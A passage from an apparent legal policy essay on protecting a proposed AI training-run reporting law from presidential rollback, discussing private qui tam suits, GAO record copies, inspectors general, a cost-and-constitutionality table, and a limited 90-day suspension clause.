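Congress could avoid most of the standing problem by letting private people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The False Claims Act has allowed such suits against dishonest contractors since 1863. In Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens (2000), the Supreme Court held that these plaintiffs have standing because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. An engineer who knew of an unreported training run could then sue even if the president refused to.

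Letting private plaintiffs sue on the government's behalf is the most powerful of the protections and the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that a private plaintiff under the False Claims Act wields executive power without a proper appointment. The government appealed, and other courts have rejected the argument. *Trump v. Slaughter* helps the challengers because it treated suing on the government's behalf as an executive power. A severability clause would protect the rest of the law if a court struck down these suits.

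### Copies and inspectors

FinCEN plans to delete its records, and lawsuits may come too late to stop it. The Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to keep information on a reporting company for at least five years after the company closes. But FinCEN has removed domestic companies from the definition of a reporting company, so it can argue that the duty no longer covers them. According to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, FinCEN will coordinate the deletion with the National Archives.

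The July House text requires developers to keep their audit reports but does not require the Under Secretary to keep any incoming reports. It also limits access to incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". An Under Secretary could cite that phrase to refuse Congress copies, leaving it with only anonymized totals.

> The Under Secretary shall keep each filing for at least ten years, even if the person that made it is no longer subject to this Act. The Under Secretary shall send a copy of each filing to the Government Accountability Office within ten days after receiving it. The Government Accountability Office shall show a filing, in a secure room and on written request, to the chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction.

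Because the ranking minority member also has access to the filings, a president's party could not keep them from Congress by controlling both chambers. The secure room reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it. A member could still read out the location of a planned training run in debate, because the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say there.

An inspector general can investigate from inside the department. Congress could require the Commerce Department's inspector general to report twice a year on how many filings arrived, how many officials read them and how many were overdue, and to report within 30 days of any suspension. These reports would reach Congress sooner than the GAO's reviews, which come every two years.

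But inspectors general cannot order anyone to act, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued. The Corporate Transparency Act assigned the Treasury's inspector general to receive complaints about the reporting system, but that did not prevent the exemption.

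Each protection has a price, and some would give a company or the president grounds for a constitutional challenge.

| Protection | Cost | Constitutional objection |
|---|---|---|
| No class exemptions | Officials cannot quickly help companies whose problems Congress did not foresee | Weak, though a president may claim his own power over security secrets |
| Comments before any cut | A harmful rule stays in force for months | None |
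| Default standards | Companies may have to follow standards that fit badly | Weak if Congress enacts the exact text |
| Duties that continue during a suspension | Companies must keep records for reports they may never file | Serious only if the law fines those who relied on officials |
| Court approval of releases | Settlements take longer | Moderate, because it limits the president's control of cases |
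| Suits by states | More people see sensitive notices, and enforcement varies | Moderate, mainly over standing |
| Private suits for a share of the penalty | Some plaintiffs will bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement | Serious |
| Copies outside the department | Another place that spies can attack | Weak while the GAO only stores and shows them |
| Inspector general's reports | A few staff | None |

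### The case for letting presidents change course

Many people would object that these protections go too far. Voters elect a president partly to change how the government works, and a law that a new president cannot adjust gives the losing side power over the winner. In *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist wrote separately that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. FinCEN relied on the same idea in its 2025 rule. Elena Kagan argued in a 2001 article, before she joined the Supreme Court, that presidential control makes agencies more accountable to the public.

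Presidents of both parties have declined to enforce laws fully. In 2013 the Obama administration postponed penalties for larger employers that did not offer health insurance beyond the date set in the statute, and it mostly left alone businesses that sold marijuana legally under state law. Supporters of AI reporting may one day want the same flexibility. If an early threshold turned out to cover hundreds of harmless fine-tuning jobs, a president could sensibly suspend those reports for a few months.

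In the TikTok case, Trump's defenders can say his delays led to a sale, which was what Congress wanted, and saved an app that 170 million people used. His critics can answer that Congress had considered how much delay to allow and chosen 90 days. Rehnquist's own argument applies only while an agency stays within the limits Congress has set.

A reporting law can leave a new president a good deal of room. He could change the counting method, drop questions that the agency had added, raise the threshold within its limits, and choose which late filers to pursue. He could not end the notices themselves or destroy the old ones without a vote in Congress. Congress could also give him an open and limited way to pause the law:

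> If the President finds that a duty under this Act is causing serious harm that Congress did not foresee, the President may suspend it once in each presidential term, for up to 90 days, by sending Congress the finding and the reasons for it. During the suspension, neither the United States nor a State may enforce the duty. Each person shall file any overdue report within 30 days after the suspension ends.

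The TikTok law's similar 90-day limit failed because only the Attorney General could enforce the law. Under this clause, a company that withheld its report after the 90 days because of the president's assurance would not be fined for relying on it, but a state could demand the report and sue if the company refused. The president would have 90 days to persuade Congress to change the law.
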